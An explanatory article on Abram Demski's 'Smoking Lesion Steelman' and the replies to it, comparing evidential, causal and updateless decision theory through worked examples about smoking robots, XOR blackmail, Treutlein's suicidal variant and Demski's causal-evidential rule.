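# The Smoking Lesion Steelman: Abram Demski's test of evidential and updateless decision theory

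## Why did the original smoking lesion fail as an argument against evidential decision theory?

The smoking lesion is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure about the world. In it, smoking is harmless, but a hidden bodily defect, the lesion, causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Philosophers have used it for decades against evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. According to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The two theories agree in most ordinary choices, because an act is usually good evidence of a good outcome only when it helps bring that outcome about.

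In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), the decision theorist Abram Demski argued that the problem in its usual form does no real damage to EDT, and then tried to build a version that would. (A steelman is the strongest form one can give to somebody else's argument.)

### The problem and the two formulas

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking. It also gives them a fatal lung cancer 99 percent of the time, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time. Smoking doesn't change the risk in either group, and nobody can tell whether they have the lesion. The question is whether someone who would enjoy a cigarette should have one.

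The smoking lesion problem grew out of a theory that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s. As Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the theory was that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. The companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Oddly, EDT implies that those people should have quit anyway.

To see why, write P(s | a) for the probability of a state of the world s given that the agent performs act a, and U(a, s) for the utility of doing a when s holds. An EDT agent ranks its acts by

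EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states. A CDT agent uses

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s).

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the act to a without changing beliefs about the act's causes. If the act has no influence on s, then P(s | do(a)) equals P(s), the probability the agent gives to s without supposing any act.

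Schwarz's textbook supplies a small set of numbers to try this on:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Probability of cancer given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 | 0.2 |

For the EDT agent, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining has 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the agent refrains. The CDT agent uses the overall probability of cancer for both actions. If that probability is 0.5, smoking is worth −4 and refraining −5, so the agent smokes. It would smoke at any probability p, because smoking is worth 1 − 10p, one point more than refraining at −10p.

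The EDT agent's choice to give up cigarettes looks like a mistake, because it doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion and only spares the agent bad news about it. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the smoking lesion seems to be a clear example.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT replied that 0.8 and 0.2 are the wrong numbers for anyone who pays attention to their own feelings. The philosopher Ellery Eells worked out this reply in the early 1980s, and Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, gave his own version.

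1. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to smoke. It has no other route to the act.
2. The agent notices this desire (the "tickle") before choosing.
3. Once the agent knows about the desire, smoking or refraining tells it nothing more about the lesion, and so nothing more about cancer.

The last step is a case of what philosophers call screening off. X screens off A from B when, for someone who already knows X, learning A says nothing more about B. Here the desire screens off the act from the lesion, which gives

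P(cancer | desire, smoke) = P(cancer | desire, refrain).

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes this point with a causal diagram. The tickle is on the path from the gene to smoking, so an agent that takes the tickle into account removes the misleading correlation, just as it would by looking up its own genes.

An invented population of 1,600 people shows the effect on the numbers. Half of them feel a strong craving for cigarettes. 90 percent of those with the craving will get cancer whatever they do, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

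| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Share who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 700 | 100 | 90% |
| No craving | 100 | 700 | 10% |

Among the 800 smokers, 630 + 10 = 640 get cancer, which is 80 percent. Among the 800 non-smokers, 90 + 70 = 160 do, which is 20 percent. These raw statistics match Schwarz's table, but in the top row smokers and abstainers have the same 90 percent risk. An EDT agent who feels the craving therefore computes 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8 for smoking and 0.9 × (−10) = −9 for refraining, and smokes. An agent with the same utilities but no craving, somebody with a mild taste for cigarettes, gets 0 for smoking and −1 for refraining, and smokes too. The margin is one point in both cases, as it was for CDT. The craving is strong evidence of cancer, but the agent has that evidence before choosing, and smoking adds nothing to it.

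Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells thought a hidden cause can influence a rational agent only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires (Eells's "metatickle") therefore already has any evidence the act could provide, so the argument doesn't require a literal itch. Jeffrey's variant concerns the agent's attitudes at the end of deliberation, because the agent acts on those.

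The defence assumes that the agent knows a lot about itself. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), Brad Armendt listed among the defence's key ideas that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, that the agent knows this, and that it is fully, or sufficiently, aware of all three. Real people often lack this awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis in 1981 and later John Pollock objected that a decision theory should give sound advice even to agents who do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that EDT may not. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her desires but not how they produce her choices. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice can still surprise and inform her. Eells replied with a version of the defence in which the agent learns about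 itself as it deliberates, but Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even this does not make EDT agree with CDT in every problem.

The objection does reopen the case, because an agent that cannot tell whether it has the craving is back to 0.8 and 0.2, and again refrains. But in the original story the lesion changes how much a person likes smoking, and so changes the utilities in the agent's own calculation. An agent that doesn't know whether it has the craving would therefore have to calculate with a preference it does not know it has. Eells complained in 1984 that this makes the fully spelled-out problem contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Partly for this reason, Soares and Levinstein used a different example against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017).

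### A correlation without smokers

Demski's own objection is separate and applies even if agents cannot introspect. He argued that the problem is ill-posed because the correlation it assumes cannot hold among EDT agents.

If the same 1,600 people all follow EDT, cannot detect their cravings, and believe the 80 and 20 percent figures, they all refrain, whether or not they have the lesion. Of these 1,600 non-smokers, 800 will still get cancer, and since nobody smokes, the 80 percent figure no longer describes anyone. If a few people do smoke by accident, through slips unrelated to the lesion, about half of them will get cancer, the same as everybody else. An EDT agent who knew that would compute −4 for smoking and −5 for refraining, and would smoke. So the belief that 80 percent of smokers get cancer is false in any population where it keeps these agents from smoking.

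One could restore the correlation by placing a single EDT agent among people who choose in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent would then have to be unaware of both this difference and her own desires. That seems right. If she knew that the smokers in the statistics had not reasoned as she does, she would have no good reason to infer her own risk from theirs. She would therefore have to be misinformed for the correlation to affect her choice, and a choice made on bad information is weak evidence against the rule she used to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that philosophers should drop the dilemma altogether.

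Demski wanted to mend it.

### What a repaired case had to do

The other well-known arguments for CDT seemed to Demski to have failed already. He said most of them fall to the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" objection, which is that followers of EDT predictably end up richer.

The most famous example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box holding $1,000. If the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, an EDT agent values taking only the closed box at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000, so it takes only the closed box. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already settled, takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two agents who reason identically must each cooperate or defect without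 communicating. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two EDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while two CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each. If only one agent defected, it would get $1,001,000 and the other would get nothing.

Philosophers first put forward both cases as reasons to adopt CDT, and many still read them that way. They think Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Demski, like most writers around LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, judged the cases by how much money the agent gets and read them as favouring EDT. Using the tickle defence to support EDT is awkward for anyone who shares that reading because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, an EDT agent that relies on it will also take both boxes.

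That left XOR blackmail, which Demski had for some time thought was the best argument for CDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He says in it that he sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Since she has the letter, the house has no termites if she pays and has termites if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The tickle defence doesn't help here, since the EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

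But the EDT agent pays only because she decides after reading the letter. Demski called a decision theory updateless when an agent applies it once, at the start of its existence, to choose a policy for everything it might later observe. (The term comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which had other features that Demski left aside.) Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent. Under a policy of paying, the letter comes whenever the house is sound, and the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Under a policy of refusing, the letter comes only when there are termites, and the expected loss is $10,000. Choosing a policy in advance gives no evidence about termites, so an updateless EDT agent refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, still count XOR blackmail against EDT, but their target is the classic theory, in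 which the agent decides after seeing the evidence. Demski thought agents should be updateless in any case, so for him the example gave no reason to prefer CDT.

Demski still wanted to know whether an updateless agent ever needs causal reasoning. He suspected that it doesn't. If so, the theory to develop was an updateless EDT, which would avoid the hard problem of saying what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. A repaired smoking lesion would test that suspicion, and if it favoured CDT, it might at least show what causal reasoning is good for.

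Demski also had a conjecture about that, which he thought he had read in a paper he could no longer find. He conjectured that EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent, which could condition on every input to its own decision, but that EDT goes wrong for imperfect agents, which cannot observe all their inputs. In his account, CDT works by "cutting the relationships which would be screened off" if the agent could observe all its inputs. The population of 1,600 fits this conjecture. An EDT agent that can observe its craving rates smoking one point better than not smoking, while one that can't rates it five points worse. A CDT agent rates smoking one point better without knowing anything about cravings.

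Newcomb's problem poses a difficulty for the conjecture because CDT seems to ignore a connection that the agent would do better to take into account. Demski's charitable answer was that the usual causal picture of the problem may be wrong, and that with the right one CDT might always do at least as well as EDT. He assumed for the sake of argument that such a picture exists. He needed an agent with a hidden input to its decision, in a population where the input and the act would stay correlated even if everyone followed EDT. He came up with robots that act on their preferences but have no beliefs about what those preferences are.

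## How do Demski's smoking robots block the tickle defence?

Each robot in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs, which are a probability distribution over the world and, if the robot follows CDT, some causal beliefs. The decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no information about the utility function, and no access to the robot's source code or the decision module's calculations. So a robot always acts on its own preferences, but can learn what they are only by observing its own actions.

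### The hunter

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The other half are non-smoke-lovers, which value it at −1 because getting something to smoke takes effort and money. All robots value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots can't remove or hide their numbers, and they have never seen the list, so a robot can't tell from its own number whether it is listed. They know everything else about the situation.

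| | Killed | Not killed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, because the hunter kills all the smoke-lovers and none of the others. But a robot that doesn't know its type still has to allow for both columns when it calculates.

The first step of the tickle defence holds for the robots, since their type affects smoking only through the utility function. The screening off in the last step also holds. Given that a robot is a smoke-lover, the chance that the hunter kills it is 1 whether or not it smokes. The middle step, where the agent notices its desire, fails. The robot has the desire and acts on it, but its epistemic module has no access to the desire, so it can condition only on the act.

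Demski's two modules thus spell out the kind of agent that Eells had found contrived.

### What EDT robots do

An EDT smoke-lover values its two acts at

EU(smoke) = 10 − 100 · P(smoke-lover | smoke)

EU(abstain) = −100 · P(smoke-lover | abstain).

The two probabilities depend on how often each type of robot smokes, which depends on the robots' calculations. Demski therefore looked for a game-theoretic equilibrium, which here is a pair of smoking rates that the robots would keep to if they knew them.

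He also assumed epsilon-exploration, meaning that every robot takes each available act with at least a small probability ε. Without it, there might be no smokers, and P(smoke-lover | smoke) would be zero divided by zero. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, impose a similar condition on an agent's model of the world, because an agent cannot condition on an act to which it gives zero probability. In their model, a hidden state influences both what the agent does and what happens to it. Demski's robots fit this model, with the robot's type as the hidden state, except that the type also determines what the robot wants.

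Non-smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke, so they do it only at the rate ε. The smoke-lovers can't settle on either of the two simple patterns:

- If they all abstain except when exploring, both types smoke equally often and smoking is no evidence of anything. The chance of being a smoke-lover is 0.5 either way, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. The smoke-lovers would start to smoke.
- If they all smoke except when exploring, almost every smoker is a smoke-lover and almost no abstainer is. Smoking is then worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would stop.

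In equilibrium, the smoke-lovers smoke at a rate slightly above ε, where smoking and not smoking are equally good. This equilibrium is stable because smoking looks worse as more smoke-lovers do it and better as fewer do. Demski suggested imagining a little noise in the robots' calculations to explain how indifferent robots end up smoking at the right rate.

A commenter on the post worked out what that rate is and checked it with a small simulation. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers among all robots, and suppose they smoke at k times the exploration rate. When ε is small, nearly everybody abstains, so P(smoke-lover | abstain) is about n. Among the few smokers, the share of smoke-lovers is kn / (kn + 1 − n). The two acts are equally good when this share is exactly 0.1 higher than n, because a tenth of the 100 points for being killed cancels the 10 points for smoking. Solving for k gives

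k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²).

Demski's example has equal numbers of the two types of robot, so n = 0.5 and k = 1.5. With 1,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1 percent, 10 non-smoke-lovers and 15 smoke-lovers smoke. The hunter kills the 15 smoke-lovers, or 60 percent of the smokers, and about 50 percent of the abstainers. A smoke-lover therefore values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at about −50.

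The formula works only while n is below 0.9. Above that, the required share of smoke-lovers among smokers would be more than 1. In such a population, even a robot that took smoking as proof of its type would expect −90 from smoking, which is better than the −100n it would expect from abstaining if everyone abstained. So a fraction p = 10 − 9/n of the smoke-lovers smoke, just enough to bring the risk among abstainers down to 90 percent.

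| Share of smoke-lovers | How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover given smoking) | Value of either act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 ε | 0.2 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 ε | 0.6 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 ε | 0.9 | −80 |
| 0.95 | 53% of the time | about 1 | −90 |

This also repairs the other fault Demski found in the original problem. Unlike the 1,600 people in the earlier example, the robots still show a correlation even though they all follow EDT and have accurate beliefs. The correlation is weaker than the textbook case's 80 and 20 percent, but strong enough to keep nearly all the smoke-lovers from smoking.

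### What CDT robots do

A CDT robot uses the same probability of being a smoke-lover for both acts. At n = 0.5, a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50, so it smokes. The hunter then kills it, as he would have if it had abstained, and its actual payoff is −90. An EDT smoke-lover that abstains, as almost all of them do, gets −100. Non-smoke-lovers abstain under both theories and get 0.

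Supporters of EDT can't answer with "Why Ain'cha Rich?" here, because smoke-lovers do better under CDT than under EDT, and non-smoke-lovers do equally well under either theory. In a population of CDT robots, the smokers do fare much worse than the abstainers, but this compares smoke-lovers with non-smoke-lovers, and a robot can't change its type by abstaining.

CDT manages this without knowing the robot's type, since smoking is worth 10 points more to a smoke-lover whether or not the hunter is coming. (Johannes Treutlein soon proposed different payoffs, for which CDT's ignorance of the type does matter.)

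### Would it help to choose a policy in advance?

Demski concluded that even an updateless EDT agent needs causal reasoning here. Unlike the agent in XOR blackmail, a robot has received no letter. It already knows nothing about its own type, so Demski saw nothing it could gain by reasoning as if it knew less.

Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. One conditions on the agent's next act, and the other on its whole policy. The two are equivalent for a robot that makes one choice and observes nothing beforehand, because its only policies are "smoke" and "abstain", and adopting either one gives the same evidence as carrying it out. The smoke-lovers therefore end up in the same equilibrium as before.

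One commenter objected that this depends on what counts as a policy. Demski is right if the robot has to choose a self-contained program, but it might instead choose a program that can consult the robot's true utility function when it runs. The commenter suggested that there is then an equilibrium in which both types turn themselves into CDT agents, although there are also worse equilibria, such as one in which the non-smoke-lovers stay with EDT and the smoke-lovers switch only some of the time.

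Demski replied that the non-smoke-lovers would not agree to it. A non-smoke-lover doesn't know its own type, so it expects that a CDT successor with access to its true utility function might smoke, which is a waste by its present values. It would rather write a dislike of smoking directly into the successor. But doing that would be evidence of its own type, and that evidence would probably remove any reason it had to switch. The commenter accepted this and called the setting "quite confusing".

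Some arithmetic supports Demski's reply. The first two columns of figures below show how each type would rate three policies at n = 0.5 if the choice of policy carried no evidence. The last column shows what the robots would actually get on average, with each robot's result measured by its own utility function.

| Policy | Smoke-lover's rating | Non-smoke-lover's rating | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
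| Always smoke | −40 | −51 | −45.5 |
| Smoke only if a smoke-lover | −45 | −50.5 | −45 |
| Never smoke | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Neither type ranks the middle policy first. The smoke-lovers would rather smoke regardless. The non-smoke-lovers mark the middle policy down by half a point, because they think they may turn out to be smoke-lovers and would then be smoking against their present wishes. Since the two types prefer different policies, a robot's choice is evidence of its type, and the original problem returns.

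On the actual averages, however, the middle policy is the best of the three. Compared with universal abstention, it gives smoke-lovers −90 instead of −100 and leaves non-smoke-lovers at 0, so nobody loses by it. An updateless EDT agent would choose it if it chose once for both types, before it had either utility function, because a single choice made for everyone gives no evidence about anyone's type. A more ignorant position would therefore help, but it is the position of the robots' designer. Demski's definition has the agent choose at the start of its own existence, when its decision module already contains a utility function. His claim holds on that definition, but it fails if the policy may take the utility function as an input and the chooser does not yet have one of its own.

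An ordinary decision rule can also use a fact that the agent doesn't know. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) observe that agents are imperfect at identifying their own beliefs, utilities and options. A decision theory already uses the agent's actual utility function, so they propose that it should also treat that function as evidence. Their "self-confident" EDT conditions on the agent's actual beliefs, utilities and options before comparing the acts. A smoke-lover therefore calculates as if it were certain of being one. Smoking comes to −90 and abstaining to −100, so it smokes. For a non-smoke-lover, smoking comes to −1 and abstaining to 0, so it abstains. Both robots choose correctly, although the epistemic module still has no information about the robot's utility function.

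The drawback is that such an agent may find its own behaviour inexplicable. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that it would bet its life, for a nickel, that its beliefs and utilities are what they are, and might well expect to die. They answer that such an agent can't reliably tell what any decision theory recommends to it. That is certainly true of Demski's robots, which don't know whether standard EDT recommends abstaining because they dislike smoking or because they like it and fear the hunter.

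### Is the fault in the robots?

Demski conceded that "this is simply a bad agent design". If an engineer let the epistemic module read the utility function, an EDT smoke-lover would see that it was choosing between −90 and −100, and would smoke. One could therefore take the case as a reason to build better robots and keep EDT. Demski allowed for this, saying the result might depend on the details of his model of ignorance.

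Demski gave three reasons for using the design anyway. It seemed to him a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, and not a particularly bad model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. Most importantly, he meant it as a toy example of what happens when an agent doesn't know an important input to its own decision, and other kinds of self-ignorance might be harder to remove. He would have preferred an example with a sensible agent, but he didn't have one.

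Isaacs and Levinstein lend some support to the second reason. They describe people who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack and are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. In their own smoking case, Susan can't tell whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes, though she can't fully read her own beliefs either, that people who prefer Camels are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer. Under standard EDT, she should refuse a Camel because accepting it would suggest that she is one of those people, even though she would enjoy it and it can't affect whether she has the condition.

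People know something about their preferences, while Demski's robots know nothing about theirs. But the equilibrium formulas suggest that EDT would still fail if the robots had a little self-knowledge. Suppose each robot had a faint inner signal of its type. Among robots whose signal leaves them 80 percent sure that they are smoke-lovers, the calculation is the same as for a population with n = 0.8, so the smoke-lovers still hardly ever smoke. At 95 percent they smoke about half the time, and at 99 percent about 91 percent of the time. With these payoffs, EDT goes badly wrong for any smoke-lover that is less than 90 percent sure of its type.

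Another commenter tried to construct an example without the strange design. An agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. It can first give up 10 points to run a computation that will move the probability of success to either 1 or 99 percent. Computing first has an expected value of 34.5, and trying blindly has one of −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent which always computes first would go wrong, because it would take trying as a sign that the computation had come out well, and so would value trying without computing at 89. The reply in the thread was that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not yet run the computation, and that the agent would also see how badly blind attempts turn out when it explores. The commenter agreed that the example conflated two things, and kept it only to illustrate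 how badly designed an agent has to be before the two theories recommend different actions.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, by Isaacs and Levinstein, gives a later counterexample in which the agent, unlike Demski's robots, knows its own aims. A prisoner knows that he wants to avoid torture, but memory erasure keeps him from knowing which of two rounds he is in. Under EDT, he pays a dollar to make a warning light show red in any later round, because paying now suggests that he has paid before and that the red light in front of him means nothing. This example would not have served Demski's purpose, because an EDT agent that chose its policy before the first round would see that paying leaves the chance of torture at 50 percent, and would keep the dollar.

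## Does the case count against evidential decision theory alone, and what rule would do better?

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein, another writer on decision theory, doubted that the smoking robot case proves anything against EDT. He said one can build a similar counterexample to CDT if an agent can act on a utility function it doesn't know. His example kept Demski's robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs.

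### The suicidal smoking lesion

In Treutlein's variant, the robots don't care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 points of happiness from smoking, but then gets terribly sick and loses 100 points unless the hunter kills it first. A non-smoke-lover that smokes loses 100 points whether or not the hunter kills it.

| | Killed | Not killed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
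| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still kills every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes always ends up with +10. Demski later called this the suicidal smoking lesion.

With equal numbers of the two types, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that a non-smoke-lover would never have a reason to smoke, whatever it believed, so a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will kill it. Smoking is then worth about +10 to the EDT smoke-lover, so it smokes. Non-smoke-lovers abstain under both theories. EDT therefore beats CDT by 10 points per smoke-lover, the same margin by which CDT beat EDT in Demski's case.

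Demski had assumed that CDT might always do at least as well as EDT if it had the right causal picture. Treutlein didn't think a wrong causal picture was the problem here, and it is hard to see what could be corrected, since smoking has no effect on a robot's type. Giving the robots better odds wouldn't be enough either. If 99 percent of them were smoke-lovers, a CDT smoke-lover would smoke with these payoffs, but it would abstain again if sickness took away more than 1,000 points. Treutlein claimed more generally that CDT will go wrong under some payoffs unless the agent is certain of its type from the start.

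EDT's success also depends on how many smoke-lovers already smoke, if the robots explore as Demski's do. Suppose the smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring. Half the smokers are then non-smoke-lovers, so an EDT smoke-lover also values smoking at −40 and keeps abstaining. It prefers to smoke only when more than 90 percent of smokers are smoke-lovers. With 1,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1 percent, 10 non-smoke-lovers smoke while exploring, so more than 90 smoke-lovers would have to be smoking already. If they are, smoking looks better as more of them do it, and they all end up smoking, but if fewer than 90 smoke, they eventually stop except when exploring. EDT may therefore get the 10 points, while CDT never gets them at these odds.

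### Whose utilities should the robot use?

Demski argued that EDT fails because the robots can't condition on all the inputs to their decision. Treutlein was not convinced. He said that an agent that can't condition on something will fail to use that information, but that this isn't a problem in itself. He thought the problem was an inconsistency in the expected utility formula. A smoke-lover calculates the probability of being a non-smoke-lover, but then values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utility function. In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover counts smoking and surviving as +10, although the only robots that smoke and survive are non-smoke-lovers, which value it at −1. In Treutlein's view, this mismatch is how the robots get "back-handed" information about their own utility function from their acts.

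His correction values each possibility by the utility function the robot would have if that possibility were true:

EU(a) = P(smoke-lover | a) · U₁(a) + P(non-smoke-lover | a) · U₂(a).

Here U₁(a) and U₂(a) are what a smoke-lover and a non-smoke-lover, respectively, get from act a, each judged by its own standards. Both types now do the same calculation and choose the same act, so the act is no longer evidence of which type the agent is, and both probabilities stay at 0.5.

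With Demski's payoffs, the formula gives smoking a value of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining a value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. Every robot therefore smokes, including the non-smoke-lovers, which each lose a point by smoking. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining has a value of 0, so every robot abstains. The formula stops the robots from managing the news, but it also stops them from acting on their own preferences, and in the variant they miss the same 10 points as under CDT.

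It is also doubtful that the original calculation was inconsistent. Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, argues that decision theory requires only that an agent maximise expected utility relative to its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could do this systematically while knowing nothing about either. On this view, the smoke-lover can use its actual values to judge an outcome in which it turns out to be a non-smoke-lover. Similarly, someone who hates cruelty can consider the possibility that she is secretly cruel without judging it by a cruel person's standards.

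Schwarz also offers a repaired smoking lesion without robots. People with the cancer gene want to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The person choosing doesn't have the gene but doesn't know that. She slightly prefers smoking and strongly prefers not getting cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would show that she doesn't have it, so EDT tells her to abstain, while CDT tells her to smoke. The correlation holds even if everybody follows EDT, because people with the gene smoke even though doing so is evidence that they will get cancer. Schwarz was not fully sure that the story is coherent. It requires a person who can't tell a mild wish for a cigarette from an irresistible one, which is a strong assumption. If the story is coherent, the case against EDT doesn't need Demski's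 two modules.

### A magic sword and a football mug

One commenter thought CDT gives the right answer in Treutlein's variant, and retold it to show why. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword will guide a good person to heroic deeds, but will make an evil person itch horribly for life. For a good person deciding whether to take it, the payoffs are +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, just as for the smoke-lover. If most people in the kingdom are evil, the commenter argued, she is probably evil too as far as she knows, so she should leave the sword alone. (With these numbers, CDT tells her to take it only if more than 90 percent of people are good.)

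The commenter accepted that a real person might do better. Such a person might get a warm feeling when she imagines wielding the sword, and infer that she is good, because an evil person wouldn't feel that. But this feeling is the tickle again, and the problem doesn't include it. In a society where people could learn about themselves only by seeing what they decided, the commenter thought there was a strong intuitive case for leaving the sword.

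The story is less convincing when one considers what other people do. Suppose that good people in this kingdom usually take the sword and evil people never do, so nobody who takes it itches. A good person who follows CDT could watch this for years and still refuse the sword, because she would keep using the share of good people in the whole population as her chance of being good.

Treutlein's comment helped bring Demski close to giving up on CDT. In October 2017 Demski described another case with the same lesson, after a conversation in which Tom Everitt pointed out that CDT doesn't use all the available information when planning. A football fan can never remember which team is his favourite, but he knows that when he buys something on impulse, it is almost always his own team's. He is looking at mugs for several teams, and he would love one with the right team on it and hate one with the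 wrong team.

Suppose there are five mugs, the right one is worth +10, a wrong one is worth −10, and the fan's purchases are right 95 percent of the time. Under EDT, buying a mug is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, so he should buy one. CDT treats the favourite team as a hidden cause of the choice and ignores what the choice reveals about it. Each mug then has a one in five chance of being right and is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, so he should not buy one.

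Like the original smoking lesion, this case raises the question of how a fan who follows either theory could be drawn to the right mug. Demski answered by adding a tiny bonus to the calculated value of anything from the fan's favourite team. If EDT rates all the mugs equally, the bonus breaks the tie, and the fan reliably buys the right one.

Demski concluded that EDT and CDT make different mistakes. EDT treats evidence as though it were influence, which is why the original robots avoid smoking. CDT correctly treats the act as having no influence on its hidden causes, but it also ignores the evidence the act gives about them. Demski wanted a rule that would use this evidence without confusing it with influence.

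### Why the "gain" rule failed

Demski had already tried to find one in his reply to Treutlein. The rule worked only for choices between two acts, and he thought it too ad hoc to be right. For each act, the agent first updates on taking it, and then asks how much better that act is than the alternative, with its beliefs about the hidden causes held fixed:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(the other act)).

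The agent takes the act with the larger gain. For a smoke-loving robot in the original case, smoking is evidence that the hunter is coming, but he would also come if the robot abstained, so smoking has a gain of −90 − (−100) = 10. Abstaining suggests that he isn't coming, in which case smoking would have been worth 10 points, so abstaining has a gain of −10 and the robot smokes. Smoking is 10 points better for this robot whether or not the hunter is coming, so the gains are the same however likely he is to come. The argument therefore doesn't need the assumption that smokers are mostly smoke-lovers, which Demski worried made it circular.

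In the suicidal variant, Demski calculated gains of 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Treutlein found a mistake in the second figure. Let p be the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstention. If the robot is a smoke-lover, abstaining costs it 10 points compared with smoking, and if it isn't, abstaining saves it 90. So

Gain(abstain) = −10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 100p.

This is larger than 10 whenever p is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, p is at most 0.5, when no smoke-lovers smoke, so the gain from abstaining is at least 40. If the smoke-lovers started to smoke, p would fall towards zero and the gain would rise towards 90. The rule therefore makes the robot abstain, just as CDT does. The problem is that a robot considering abstention takes it as a sign of being a non-smoke-lover, and so counts as a gain avoiding a sickness it was never going to suffer.

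Demski conceded the point. Treutlein also noticed a resemblance to Benchmark Theory, which the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed in 2013. Treutlein suspected that a rule of this kind could lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a problem he credited to a 2012 argument by Ahmed.

### What CEDT recommends

Demski's October proposal, causal-evidential decision theory (CEDT), drops the comparison between gains. An act a* is acceptable only if

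a* is among the acts a that maximise E(U | a*, do(a)).

The chosen act must be the best intervention after the agent updates on having chosen it. To check this, the agent can suppose that it will choose some act, infer what that implies about itself, and then compare its options as a CDT agent would. The choice is stable if the agent would not now rather do something else.

The idea came from correlated equilibria in game theory. One way to set these up is to give each player advice from an outside source about what to do. This is an equilibrium if every player still wants to follow the advice after hearing it. Demski was struck that these players know which act they will take and still find it the best one.

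The rule needs an intervention in its second step because, as Schwarz points out, a person who is certain she will smoke can no longer condition on not smoking. She can still ask what would happen if an intervention stopped her from smoking.

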